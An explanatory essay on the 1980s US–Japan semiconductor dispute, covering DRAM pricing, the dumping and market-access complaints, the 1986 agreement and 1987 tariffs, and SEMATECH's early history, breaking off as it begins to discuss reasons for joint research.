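# The 1980s US–Japan Semiconductor Conflict and SEMATECH as a Precedent for Chip Industrial Policy

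## How Japan came to lead in memory chips, and what American firms complained of

The US–Japan semiconductor conflict was a 1980s trade dispute over computer chips, especially memory chips. American companies invented these products and led the market until the late 1970s. By 1986, Japanese electronics companies held about three-quarters of world sales of the main type of memory chip, and most American producers had stopped making it. The United States responded with a trade agreement in 1986, tariffs on Japanese goods in 1987, and SEMATECH, a research consortium funded jointly by chipmakers and the Pentagon. People have drawn on the episode ever since in arguments about industrial policy, meaning government action to change which industries a country has or how well they do.

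### What a DRAM is, and why its price collapses

The quarrel over prices concerned two kinds of memory chip, DRAMs and EPROMs. DRAMs (dynamic random-access memories) hold a computer's working data, and made up only 7 percent of American chip purchases in 1985. EPROMs, which keep their data without power and which users can erase and rewrite, made up another 3 percent. DRAMs are standardised, so a buyer can swap one firm's 64K DRAM (which stores roughly 64,000 bits) for another's and notice almost no difference. For that reason, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) describes the DRAM market as close to perfect competition.

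DRAMs come in generations. The 4K chip appeared in 1973, the 16K in 1976, the 64K in 1979 and the 256K in 1982. Customers switch quickly to a new generation once it costs no more per bit than the old one. A firm that is late with the new chip can lose its sales and its investment in the old chip within months.

A chipmaker must spend heavily on research and plant before it can sell a chip. Flamm (1993), in *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value*, puts the industry's research spending at almost 15 percent of sales and its capital spending at 15 to 20 percent. Once the plant is built, an extra chip costs little to make, and that cost falls as the firm gains experience, an effect economists call learning by doing. Chipmakers process discs of silicon called wafers, each carrying many chips, of which only some work. If a wafer costs *c* to process and yields *w* working chips, and each working chip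 costs *d* to finish, the running cost per working chip is *d* + *c*/*w*. Experience raises *w*. If a $400 wafer yields 50 working chips (the figures are invented), processing costs $8 a chip; if it yields 200, processing costs $2 a chip. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers*, point out that when the experience stays inside the firm, it works like an economy of scale and favours the firm that has already produced most.

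When demand falls, a firm with a finished factory does better to sell at any price above running cost than to leave the factory idle. Firms also learn by producing, so making a chip today, even one sold at a loss, lowers the cost of next year's chips. A firm may therefore reasonably sell below even its current marginal cost (the cost of making one more chip), which Flamm calls forward pricing. Because every producer has the same incentives, hardly any cut output, and the fall in demand leads almost entirely to lower prices.

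### Merchants and captives

American chipmakers did not all want that price to rise. Merchant producers, which made chips to sell to others, stood to gain from higher prices and less Japanese competition. They included Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), National Semiconductor and Micron, a small firm in Idaho. Captive producers such as IBM and AT&T made chips mainly for their own products, but higher prices would raise their costs because none could make every type of chip it needed. Even IBM, the largest chipmaker in the world in the mid-1980s, bought many of its chips from others.

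Texas Instruments fitted neither camp neatly. It was a merchant, but it had factories in Japan and shipped chips home from them.

Executives from five merchant firms, which made chips to sell to other companies, founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1977. In 1982 the SIA admitted IBM and other captive producers, which made chips for their own use, to gain influence in Washington. The merchant firms then had to agree on trade policy with their own customers. As a result, although the industry was seeking protection, the SIA never filed a dumping complaint, and it encouraged the US and Japanese governments to abolish most tariffs on chips, which they did in early 1985. By the association's count, American firms themselves shipped in three-quarters of US chip imports.

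### How far the market moved

The size of the American loss depends on what one counts. Hart (1987), in *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute*, reproduces industry estimates for integrated circuits, the broad class of chips that includes DRAMs, and these are hard to reconcile with the DRAM figures.

| Market | Years | US share | Japanese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World DRAM sales | 1978 to 1986 | 70% to 20% | under 30% to about 75% | Irwin |
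| Integrated circuits, open-market sales | 1978 to 1986 | 60% to 43% | 24% to 46% | Hart |
| Integrated circuits, captive output included | 1978 to 1985 | 68% to 67% | 18% to 27% | Hart |

The American share of production barely changed if IBM's output is counted. The losses were among merchant firms, which sold chips to other companies, and were worst in DRAMs.

In 1985 the DRAM market shrank by about 60 percent in value. American shipments of small computers, which had grown fivefold between 1981 and 1984, fell by 8 percent, while chip factories kept running. The price of a 64K DRAM fell from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by the middle of 1985, and the price of a 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. The merchants went from a pretax profit of over 14 percent of sales to a loss of almost 10 percent. Mostek went bankrupt, and Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs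 and turned to other chips. Fifteen American firms had once made the 4K DRAM, but Texas Instruments and Micron were now the only merchants still making DRAMs. IBM and AT&T continued to make them for their own use.

Japanese firms lost money too. The trade publication Tech Monitor put the 1985–86 losses of American memory producers at $2 billion and those of their Japanese competitors at $4 billion.

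### Why Japanese firms won

The SIA's explanation, given in a 1983 report, was that the Japanese government had targeted the industry. The association estimated that the state had provided between $507 million and $2 billion in funds, tax breaks and other advantages from 1976 to 1982. Its best-known example was the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) programme of 1976–79, through which Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) gave $200 million, plus interest-free loans, to companies including Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba. The firms set up joint laboratories to work on manufacturing technology and circuit design, but developed products separately. According to Hart, they spent a substantial part of the money on American manufacturing and testing equipment.

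Irwin calls this support "modest at best" beside similar American programmes. In *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), a shorter account, he writes that the industry's sympathisers "wholly exaggerated" the role of MITI and industrial policy. In 1986–87 he had been on the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers, one of the Washington agencies most sceptical of the industry's case. The support does look small beside what Japanese firms spent themselves. Hart puts Japanese chip output at $2.5 billion in 1978, and over the following years the firms spent an average of 28 percent of sales on plant and equipment. That implies roughly $700 million of capital spending in a single year, against about $50 million a year from the VLSI programme. Even the SIA's upper estimate of the support comes to less than $300 million a year.

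But the budget may be the wrong thing to measure. Borrus, Tyson and Zysman (1984), in *Creating Advantage*, concede that the VLSI programme was cheap but still conclude that government policy was "absolutely indispensable". Their account begins in the 1960s, when Japanese chipmakers were far behind. The government barred foreign firms from wholly owned subsidiaries and majority stakes, and until 1974 importing an integrated circuit with more than 200 elements required special permission. An American company that wanted any part of the market had to license its technology. MITI required it to license every Japanese firm that asked, at a single royalty rate, so that Japanese firms could not bid up the price against one another. Texas Instruments held out by withholding its patents. In 1968 it settled for half of a joint venture with Sony and promised to take no more than 10 percent of the Japanese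 market.

According to this argument, protection let Japanese firms build up volume at home and then export. The VLSI programme came at the start of a technology cycle, when research is riskiest but does not yet cost much, and it spread the results among competitors. NTT, the state telephone monopoly, then bought the new chips at premium prices. In late 1982 it also handed over designs for a 256K DRAM, and by 1984 six Japanese firms were offering samples some six to nine months ahead of American merchant chipmakers. The argument depends on the claim that the factories, skills and customers gained through subsidy and protection remain after the policy ends.

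Irwin agrees with Borrus and colleagues that Japan restricted imports and investment until 1975. They disagree about what would have happened without the restrictions, which neither account tests. Borrus and colleagues make a good case that policy explains why Japan had a serious chip industry by the mid-1970s, but they are less convincing on why that industry then beat the Americans. Europe still had a 17 percent tariff on chips in the mid-1980s, yet it produced about 5 percent of the world's integrated circuits. Borrus and colleagues themselves say that policy only widened what firms could do, and they credit the rest of Japan's success to the firms' mastery of manufacturing.

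The rival explanation that best fits the dates is investment. Between 1978 and 1985 Japanese firms put 28 percent of sales into capital spending, while American firms put in 16 percent. American firms were slow to add capacity after the 1974–75 recession. When demand surged in 1977 they could not meet it, and Japanese entrants took 40 percent of the 16K market by 1979. The pattern repeated in the 1981–82 recession, when Japanese firms kept building, moved to the 64K chip, and had 70 percent of that market by the end of 1981. They could afford to keep investing because most were large electronics groups that used many of their own chips, and they often had a main bank that owned shares in them and would lend in bad years. Irwin cites research showing that Japanese firms with such bank ties invested more through financial distress than firms without them. Borrus and colleagues accept this account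 of investment but attribute the cheap capital partly to the government.

Other causes mattered for a generation or two of chips. At a 1981 conference, a Hewlett-Packard representative reported that Japanese 16K chips had far fewer defects than American ones. American producers heatedly denied this and later conceded it, but by then customers had moved long-term contracts to Japan. By 1984, though, Borrus and colleagues saw no significant difference in quality, so defects cannot explain the Japanese lead in 256K chips. The strong dollar of the early 1980s made American exports more expensive, but it came too late to explain the losses in 16K chips. American firms also caused some of their own trouble. Japanese engineers made the 64K chip by simply enlarging the 16K design and using refined versions of existing equipment, while many American firms tried new designs and processes and arrived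 late. They were also unprepared for the shift to CMOS, a manufacturing technology that Japanese firms already favoured.

### The complaint about dumping

Dumping once meant selling abroad for less than at home. Since the 1970s, US trade law has also covered imports sold below a "fair value" that officials calculate from estimated production costs. According to Flamm, the Commerce Department takes roughly the full average cost, including research and plant, and adds 8 percent for profit. The government imposes duties if the department finds dumping and the International Trade Commission, a separate federal body, finds that the imports have injured an American industry.

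Micron, which did not then belong to the SIA, filed the first dumping petition on June 24, 1985, against NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Oki over 64K DRAMs. It acknowledged that prices in the United States might be slightly higher than in Japan, so its whole case depended on showing that the Japanese firms were selling below cost. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor followed in September with a petition on EPROMs. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on 256K and later DRAMs without a company petition. Clyde Prestowitz, the official who proposed the case, wanted "shock treatment" that would give American negotiators some leverage.

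The evidence was ample under the legal test. In March 1986 the department made a preliminary finding that Japanese firms were selling 256K and larger DRAMs below fair value by margins of about 20 to 109 percent. This is weak evidence of foul play, because nearly every producer with high fixed costs sells below average cost in a slump, and American firms, which the rule did not bind, could do so freely. Flamm argues that pricing below *marginal* cost would be a better warning sign, but that in chips even this can be innocent because of learning. He takes no position on whether Japanese firms were practising predation, which means taking losses to drive rivals out and recouping those losses later through monopoly prices. Borrus and colleagues, writing before the slump, suspected that Japanese firms' readiness to lose money on 64K chips showed "a strategic determination to eliminate U.S. competition".

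The events of 1985 fit a glut better than predation. Japanese firms also had losses and layoffs, and their share of the American market fell after 1984. A federal working group calculated that falling demand caused three-quarters of the drop in American chip companies' revenue that year, and lost market share only a quarter. But Irwin grants that the Japanese firms' rapid expansion made the price collapse worse. A market measured in dollars also shrinks when prices fall, so overcapacity may have caused some of the decline attributed to demand. Still, overbuilding is not predation, and American memory buyers benefited from the lower prices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a reply to the SIA that Japanese competition hurt some Americans and helped others.

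### The complaint about a closed market

The captive producers, which made chips for their own products, could support a campaign to sell more chips in Japan because it threatened no one's supply. On June 14, 1985, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) petitioned under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. Intel and AMD had backed a draft that called for import restraints if talks failed, but the SIA dropped that demand after IBM and other large buyers objected.

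The American firms' main evidence was their market shares in 1984. They had over 83 percent of chip sales in the United States, 55 percent in Europe, 47 percent in other markets, and 11 percent in Japan. Their share in Japan had stayed near 10 percent for a decade, even though Tokyo had formally opened the market in 1975.

Irwin suggests that American firms' small share of the Japanese market may not have been the result of unfair exclusion. Each country's firms dominated their home market and split the rest, with American firms stronger in Europe because they had long owned factories inside its tariff barrier. In 1984 Japanese firms supplied about 12 percent of the chips used in the United States, and American firms had about the same share in Japan. The two countries also used chips differently, with consumer electronics taking 47 percent in Japan and 8 percent in the United States. By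 the SIA's own figures, foreign firms had nearly 20 percent of the Japanese market, excluding chips that Japanese companies made for themselves.

Japan's ten largest chipmakers were also its largest chip buyers, and they kept foreign chips out by buying from one another under long-standing arrangements. Borrus and colleagues thought that these habits grew out of the years of official protection, but admitted that they had never obtained the purchasing data to test their account. Private buying habits were a legal problem for the SIA because Washington had so far used Section 301 only against government policies, and the association could point to past Japanese policies but not to a current one that blocked imports. Some American chipmakers had themselves dropped distributors who agreed to carry Japanese products.

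The petition succeeded largely because trade politics had changed, and the strength of its evidence mattered little. In 1982 the US Trade Representative had advised the SIA against filing. By 1985 the trade deficit had grown so large that the Reagan administration feared Congress would pass a protectionist law, and it needed a case for opening a foreign market. The next Trade Representative took up the SIA's petition within a month. The deadlines for that case and for the pending dumping decisions eventually fell on the same day, so Japan had until July 31, 1986 to settle both.

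## The 1986 agreement and the 1987 tariffs: price floors and a market-share target

The United States and Japan reached a deal shortly before midnight on July 30, 1986, a day ahead of the deadline, and signed it on September 2. The deal set a minimum price for Japanese memory chips, which settled the American dumping cases, and a target for foreign chip sales in Japan, which settled the complaint about a closed market. GATT's *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986) contains the signed text, which sets a five-year term ending on July 31, 1991. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the treaty that then governed most world trade.) Reagan's *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (1986), written a month before the signing, gave the end date as March 31, 1991.

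### The price floor

Japanese exporters of EPROMs and of DRAMs of 256K and above signed separate agreements with the Commerce Department, which suspended its dumping cases in return. According to Irwin, each firm reported its American sales and its actual and expected production costs. Every quarter the department used these figures to set each firm's minimum price, called its foreign market value (FMV). Because each firm had its own FMV, a low-cost producer could still undercut its rivals.

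The agreement also had firms report to MITI on a list of other chips, including microprocessors, and its accounting rules for those reports defined cost broadly. Cost included idle time on the production line, a share of the company's research and interest payments, and overheads of at least 10 percent of manufacturing cost. The rules then added 8 percent for profit, as American dumping law does. Bartl (1992) gives the same formula for the FMVs in a law-review note, *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, though he says the firms' data reached the Commerce Department through MITI.

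This formula suits an industry with quickly falling costs poorly. In an invented example, a chip costs $6 to make today, the firm expects that cost to fall to $2 in a year, and it charges $4. Cost plus 8 percent gives a floor of $6.48. The dumping margin is the gap between the floor and the price, divided by the price, which here is (6.48 − 4) / 4, or 62 percent. But the firm may make money over the chip's life. If it sells one million chips this year at $4 and three million next year at $3, it takes in $13 million and spends $12 million. Under the floor, it would have to charge at least $6.48 now, so it would sell fewer chips and gain production experience more slowly.

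The quarterly revisions lowered the floor as costs fell, but only after a delay. The department based the first FMVs, set in August 1986, on old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Electronics companies warned that they might have to move production abroad. The SIA, the chipmakers' lobby, then brought the department better data, and the next quarter's floors were lower.

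A price floor that applied only in the United States would have hurt American companies. Computer makers would have paid more for chips than their foreign competitors did, and Japanese chipmakers would have shifted their cheap chips to Europe and Asia, where American chipmakers also sold. MITI had offered a floor of this kind in early 1986, and the SIA had turned it down. The American side therefore wanted Japan to stop dumping everywhere, but it got a weaker commitment for sales outside the United States. For the American market, Japan promised to "take appropriate actions" to prevent exports below fair value. For third countries, it promised only to "monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices". MITI later denied that this obliged it to stop anything. The Americans could point to the sentence's opening words, "in order to prevent dumping", which do imply some duty to act. But as Irwin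 notes, nobody had proved that Japanese firms were dumping in those countries, and the United States had no authority to police prices there.

### The market-share target

In the main text of the agreement, Japan's government undertook to "impress upon" Japanese companies the need to use the opportunities for foreign suppliers, and both governments expected "gradual and steady" improvement, but the text gave no figure for foreign sales in Japan. The figure was in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). In it, Japan's government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that within five years foreign-owned companies would make "at least slightly above 20 percent" of chip sales in Japan. Tokyo thought that this "can be realized" and welcomed the prospect. According to the letter, success depended on competition, the efforts of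 sellers and buyers, and both governments.

American officials read this as a commitment. Clayton Yeutter, the US Trade Representative, had asked for 20 percent at a meeting in Tokyo that May, and Washington had suspended its cases in exchange for the deal. Japanese officials could reply that they had only acknowledged someone else's hope, subject to conditions they did not control. On the wording alone, the Japanese reading is better, since the letter never promises the result. Secrecy let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, but it hurt Washington more, because American officials were trying to hold Japan to a text they could not make public. Yeutter's office withheld the letter even from other US agencies, although the Financial Times had already printed part of it.

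The figure came out of bargaining. Studies for the SIA had estimated that American firms would hold 24 to 40 percent of the Japanese market if it were open. MITI had offered American firms 20 percent of purchases by Japan's five largest chip users, but the SIA rejected the offer because it would have raised the American share of the whole market to only about 13 percent.

When the two governments renewed the agreement in June 1991, they moved the market-share target into the public text, extended the deadline to the end of 1992, and added that the target was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". This settled the argument in Japan's favour on paper, but Irwin writes that the SIA and the Trade Representative kept treating the figure as guaranteed.

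### Production cuts and tariffs

Japan's government had made a promise about chip prices, which private companies set. MITI could raise them only by getting companies to sell fewer chips, and it had no legal power to order cuts. It published quarterly forecasts of supply and demand and urged manufacturers to keep their output in line with them. It also used export licences, which Japan already required to keep sensitive technology from communist countries. According to GATT's *Japan* (1988), a dispute panel report, MITI lowered the value above which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen in January 1987. The number of applications almost doubled, and some took months to process. The result was a voluntary export restraint, a limit that Japan put on its own exports under American pressure, but it targeted a price instead of a quantity.

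At first many firms evaded the controls. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia and smuggled them into the United States through Canada or Mexico. A car trunk could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 per chip made one trip worth some $50,000. According to Irwin, the Japanese arm of Texas Instruments was reportedly among the least cooperative firms in cutting output.

In February 1987 MITI asked producers to cut output by 10 percent. Bartl, relying on the business press, puts the cut at 32 percent shortly before the American tariffs and at 50 percent afterwards. The SIA's president accused MITI of creating artificial shortages, but the cuts seem to have been predictable, since the price could not rise while producers were selling off a surplus. Clyde Prestowitz, who had pushed for the government's own dumping case, called the outcome "a government-led cartel" and said Japan had little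 choice.

The Reagan administration concluded that Japan was still breaking the agreement. It calculated that Japanese DRAMs were selling in third countries at an average of 59 percent of fair value. Central Intelligence Agency officers lured sales agents of Oki, a Japanese chipmaker, into selling DRAMs below their FMV in Hong Kong, and American officials presented the invoices to Japanese negotiators. On April 17, 1987, the president imposed 100 percent tariffs on Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, affecting $300 million in trade. Officials left chips off the list and chose goods that Americans could mostly buy from other suppliers.

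The administration attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market access. The market-access part is difficult to defend. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market had hardly moved, from 8.5 percent in the second quarter of 1986 to 8.6 percent in the second half of the year. But more than four years remained to reach the target, and both governments had agreed that improvement should be gradual.

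President Reagan promised to remove the tariffs once there was "firm and continuing evidence" of compliance (Reagan Library, 1987). He lifted $51 million of the tariffs imposed over dumping in June 1987, just before a summit of the leading industrial countries, and the administration lifted the other $84 million in November. The $165 million imposed over market access stayed until the agreement was renewed in 1991. By then, companies had found ways around some of the tariffs. According to Bartl, Toshiba moved some computer production to the United States, and some firms imported circuit boards with enough chips missing that they counted as parts.

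Irwin reports that Japanese firms followed MITI's guidance more closely after the tariffs, and that some ministry officials were said to be secretly pleased.

### What happened to chip prices

DRAM prices normally fall quickly after a chip's introduction, but the price of a 256K chip rose nearly 60 percent, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a boom in computer sales, and also to MITI's production cuts, which by then had held back investment in new factories. Bartl adds two other causes, a natural disaster at a Hitachi factory and producers' switch to the next generation of chips. Neither estimates how much each cause contributed.

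The price floor by itself probably explains little of the jump in DRAM prices. American DRAM prices stayed well above estimates of the FMVs, so the FMVs were not holding them up. EPROMs were also subject to FMVs, yet their price did not jump similarly. American firms still made EPROMs in quantity, whereas Japanese firms controlled most of the DRAM supply. Demand cannot be the whole explanation either, because long-term contract prices in Japan hardly changed. Irwin suggests that Japanese producers gave scarce chips to their established customers first. He also cites evidence that the production controls helped these producers coordinate and keep export prices high, even after MITI had loosened its control.

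Computer makers bore much of the cost. By Bartl's account, memory chips came to nearly half the cost of a small computer, and Sun Microsystems had a five-month backlog on one of its workstations. Singapore also complained, telling the GATT panel that the price of a DRAM there had risen from $1.80 to $2.70 and that waiting times, previously four to six weeks, had grown to as much as three months.

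Much of the money went to the companies that the United States had accused of dumping. Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in profit on the new 1M DRAM in 1988 alone, which the companies could spend on research and new plants. High prices also helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, South Korean firms that the agreement did not cover. Irwin writes that this "accelerated" their entry into the market, though he does not estimate by how much. Samsung later overtook Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM producer.

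The American winners in DRAMs were Texas Instruments and Micron, the two US firms still making the chips for sale. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. No American firm that had left the business came back. In 1989 several chip and computer companies tried to set up a joint DRAM producer called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 after big buyers such as Apple and Sun declined to commit to future purchases.

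In a rough 1994 estimate that Irwin reports, the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott calculated that the agreement cost American chip buyers $1.2 billion, while American producers gained $260 million and foreign producers gained $835 million. They estimated that American chip employment rose by about 2,300, which means buyers lost more than $500,000 for each job. About 70 cents of every dollar buyers lost went to foreign producers. Irwin also cites a rough calculation by Arthur Denzau that for each job saved in DRAMs, one was lost in computer manufacturing. Neither estimate measures whether the United States gained in the longer term from keeping Micron and Texas Instruments in the business.

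### How the price floor ended

The third-country part of the agreement was the first to fail. The European Community complained to GATT in October 1986 that Japan was raising prices for European chip buyers. Japan replied that MITI's requests were not legally binding, that companies limited exports in their own interest, and that the licence delays were purely administrative. In March 1988 the GATT panel found that Japan's controls on exports to third countries broke the rule against export restrictions, holding that a measure could count as a restriction without being legally binding. Japan had undermined its own defence in April 1987, when it tried to satisfy Washington with a paper saying that it had "exercised administrative guidance to achieve production cut-backs".

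The panel did not rule on the American price floor, and it found no evidence that Japan's efforts to promote sales of foreign chips in Japan favoured American companies over other foreign ones. Raghavan (1989), in *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*, reported that Japan would collect export prices only after shipment and would abolish the committee that produced the forecasts. According to Irwin, however, Japan stopped monitoring exports to third countries altogether. Europe had objected to price floors, but in 1989 it agreed with Japan on minimum prices for chips sold in Europe.

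American computer makers got the remaining price floors removed. They had complained since 1986 but had no organisation of their own to lobby for them. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project, whose first task was the chip agreement. Chip makers and computer makers now wanted opposite things, and the Trade Representative's office told them to settle it between themselves. In October 1990 they proposed that the Commerce Department stop setting FMVs but keep a fast procedure for new dumping complaints, and that the market-share target stay. The 1991 agreement largely followed their proposal.

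Computer makers and chipmakers explained the compromise at a March 1991 hearing, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Renewal of the United States-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (1991). Joseph Canion, the head of Compaq, recalled the shortages and high prices and said that computer companies "abhor the idea of managed trade". But he also wanted American chip suppliers to survive so that his industry had several sources to buy from. Jerry Junkins, the head of Texas Instruments, spoke for the SIA and said the agreement was becoming a success. He said that dumping had stopped and that, because chips have such short product lives, a remedy that comes months or years after the damage is too late.

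His argument has some force for EPROMs. Bartl credits the agreement with reviving American EPROM makers and letting them keep their lead, although he does not test what would have happened without it. The agreement came too late for DRAMs, because most American producers had left the market before the governments signed it.

### Did the target open Japan's market?

Junkins denied that the 20 percent figure was managed trade, meaning trade in which governments fix the results. He called it a "benchmark" for judging how open Japan's market was. Japan's informal barriers were hard to identify, so a figure at least gave both governments something to check. But nobody knew what share foreign firms would have won in an open market. The computer makers' older trade association had called 20 percent "arbitrary".

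Foreign firms' share rose to 13.6 percent by the third quarter of 1989 and then stalled, and was 13.4 percent in early 1991. It reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992, which surprised almost everyone, and fell back to nearly 18 percent in mid-1993. Irwin opposes such targets but thinks this one probably helped. MITI surveyed companies' purchasing plans and pressed them to buy foreign chips, while American firms expanded their presence in Japan. Another explanation is that Japanese demand shifted towards products in which American firms were strong, such as Intel's microprocessors. Irwin rejects it because the sales figures by chip type that C. Fred Bergsten and Marcus Noland published in 1993 largely don't support it.

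However, Irwin also says that a weak Japanese economy pushed the foreign share above the 20 percent target in 1992. The share can rise when Japanese firms sell less, even if foreign firms sell no more. The jump came after the 1991 renewal and during the slowdown, so its timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Official pressure probably raised foreign sales somewhat, but the 20.2 percent figure is poor evidence of how much.

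The SIA had once said that market forces would take over after foreign firms reached 20 percent. When they did, it refused to give up targets, and some in the industry wanted a higher one. After the foreign share slipped in 1993, the Clinton administration called for emergency talks. That December, a MITI official told the Wall Street Journal that "we will never again negotiate a semiconductor-type arrangement".

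## SEMATECH and the attempts to measure what it did

The trade agreement covered prices and purchases but did not directly address Japan's lead in running factories. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in a talk printed in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers as American ones in the same time with the same equipment. SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", was an attempt to close that gap through joint research. Its founders took the idea partly from Japan's VLSI programme.

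### How the consortium worked

A group of American chip and computer companies incorporated SEMATECH in August 1987. That December, Congress authorised the Defense Department to match their contributions with up to $100 million a year for five years, giving the consortium a budget of about $200 million a year. The Pentagon was interested in the supply of chips for weapons. Its research agency, DARPA, oversaw the grant. But the companies chose the research, and Congress limited the department's power to change it.

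*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the terms of membership. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. A company with sales of $50 million would have paid 2 percent, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3 percent. Small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford to join. Members also lent engineers, who made up about 220 of the 400 technical staff and spent 6 to 30 months at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members could still do any research they liked on their own.

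Irwin and Klenow list 14 founding members of SEMATECH. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, count 13 charter members in 1987 and 14 members in 1988, so one company seems to have joined slightly late. Only American-owned companies could belong. Irwin and Klenow say SEMATECH refused Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, while Flamm and Wang say it refused NEC, which had an American factory, that year. Both companies may have applied, or one account may have the wrong name.

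### From a model factory to grants for equipment makers

The original plan was to build a factory and pass on what it taught. SEMATECH would run two production lines, one using DRAM technology from IBM and the other using technology from AT&T for SRAM, a faster kind of memory. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) set out three phases. The consortium would first show that it could make chips with features 0.8 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), then move to 0.5 microns with American equipment where possible, and finally reach world leadership. The founders had promised leadership by the end of 1992. In April 1989 SEMATECH put that back to the middle of 1993, as GAO's *SEMATECH's Start-up Activities* records. (GAO is the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress.)

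The factory was a poor start. SEMATECH spent $177 million in 1988 and 1989 building it and renovating offices. Moore recalled that some members expected the next generation of technology while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. They also discovered that they could improve little without running a factory at full volume, which made no sense for a consortium that could not sell the chips.

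In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced plants from American suppliers. SEMATECH shifted its money towards those suppliers. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991, according to figures that Irwin and Klenow cite. By 1992 the consortium was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity. David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, described the change at the National Research Council's symposium as a move from horizontal collaboration among competitors to vertical collaboration between companies and their suppliers. Working together on equipment was safer because every member needed better equipment, whereas they competed with each other in chips.

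Much of this work was unglamorous. Silicon Valley Group, an equipment maker, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once to satisfy different customers' requests for one machine. A SEMATECH team ranked the subsystems, the top ten became the standard version, and development took nine months less. SEMATECH also wrote a model for comparing machines by running costs and defective wafers as well as purchase price, and at least eight members adopted it.

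SEMATECH at first required suppliers that took its money to sell the resulting equipment only to members for a year. Suppliers needed customers worldwide to survive, so in 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to a right for members to order and receive the equipment first. Rockwell, a member, pointed out that American equipment makers could compete only if they also sold to Japanese chipmakers, and that those sales reduced any advantage for the American chipmakers that had paid for the research.

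Three members left SEMATECH, starting with LSI Logic and Micron, which announced their withdrawal in January 1992. Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had abandoned work on better chipmaking processes in favor of cash grants to equipment companies.

SEMATECH came close to its technical goals but fell short of its promise. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (July 1992) found the consortium on schedule to make chips with 0.35-micron features, using only American equipment, by the end of 1992. However, SEMATECH and several of its members said this would only bring American equipment level with Japan's.

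GAO also gave figures from VLSI Research, a market research firm, for the share of chips that passed their last electrical test on the wafer. In 1987 the average was 79 percent in Japan and 60 percent in the United States; in 1991 it was 93 and 84 percent. VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap, but it had already shrunk from 19 points to 11 by 1989, when SEMATECH was still fitting out its factory and changing its plans. American companies probably achieved much of that improvement on their own.

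### The case of GCA

SEMATECH's largest research effort was in lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto a wafer. By 1991 Japanese companies held more than 80 percent of the world market for steppers, the machines that print these patterns. SEMATECH spent $145 million on lithography between 1988 and 1992, mostly with two American suppliers, Silicon Valley Group and GCA. The conglomerate General Signal had rescued GCA from debt and losses in 1988.

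SEMATECH bought 14 of GCA's improved steppers and placed them in four members' factories for testing. IBM then bought its four for a total of $2.3 million, and AMD leased two and returned two. GAO reported that the two suppliers' newer machines had closed the technology gap with Japan, and Digital Equipment, a computer maker and SEMATECH member, chose GCA's machines for a new plant. Even so, GCA lost about $7 million in the first nine months of 1992. Tech Monitor reported that General Signal wanted to sell GCA and expected an after-tax charge of $58.2 million.

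SEMATECH could pay for a better machine, but it did not require its members to buy enough of them to keep the supplier profitable. The policy looks successful if judged by GCA's technology, but not if judged by the company's finances. SEMATECH had at least also backed Silicon Valley Group, which unveiled its own stepper for 0.35-micron chips in June 1992.

### The end of federal money

Congress renewed the grant after the first five years, but in 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop taking federal money. Irwin and Klenow, writing in 1995, expected the funding to last through fiscal year 1997. Flamm and Wang say it ended in fiscal 1996, and their date is more reliable because they wrote after the event. Moore put the government's total contribution at about $850 million.

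SEMATECH also dropped its ban on foreign companies. In 1995 it decided to work with foreign chipmakers on equipment for 300-millimetre wafers. Suppliers could not afford to develop new machines for both the old and new wafer sizes, so the whole industry had to switch together. SEMATECH set up International SEMATECH in 1998 and became that organisation the following year. It soon had eight American and five foreign members. By its 25th anniversary in 2012, its members and partners accounted for about half of the world's chip production, according to gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years*.

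### Two reasons to do research together

Whether the public benefited from its $850 million depends partly on why the companies needed a consortium. Irwin and Klenow test two explanations.

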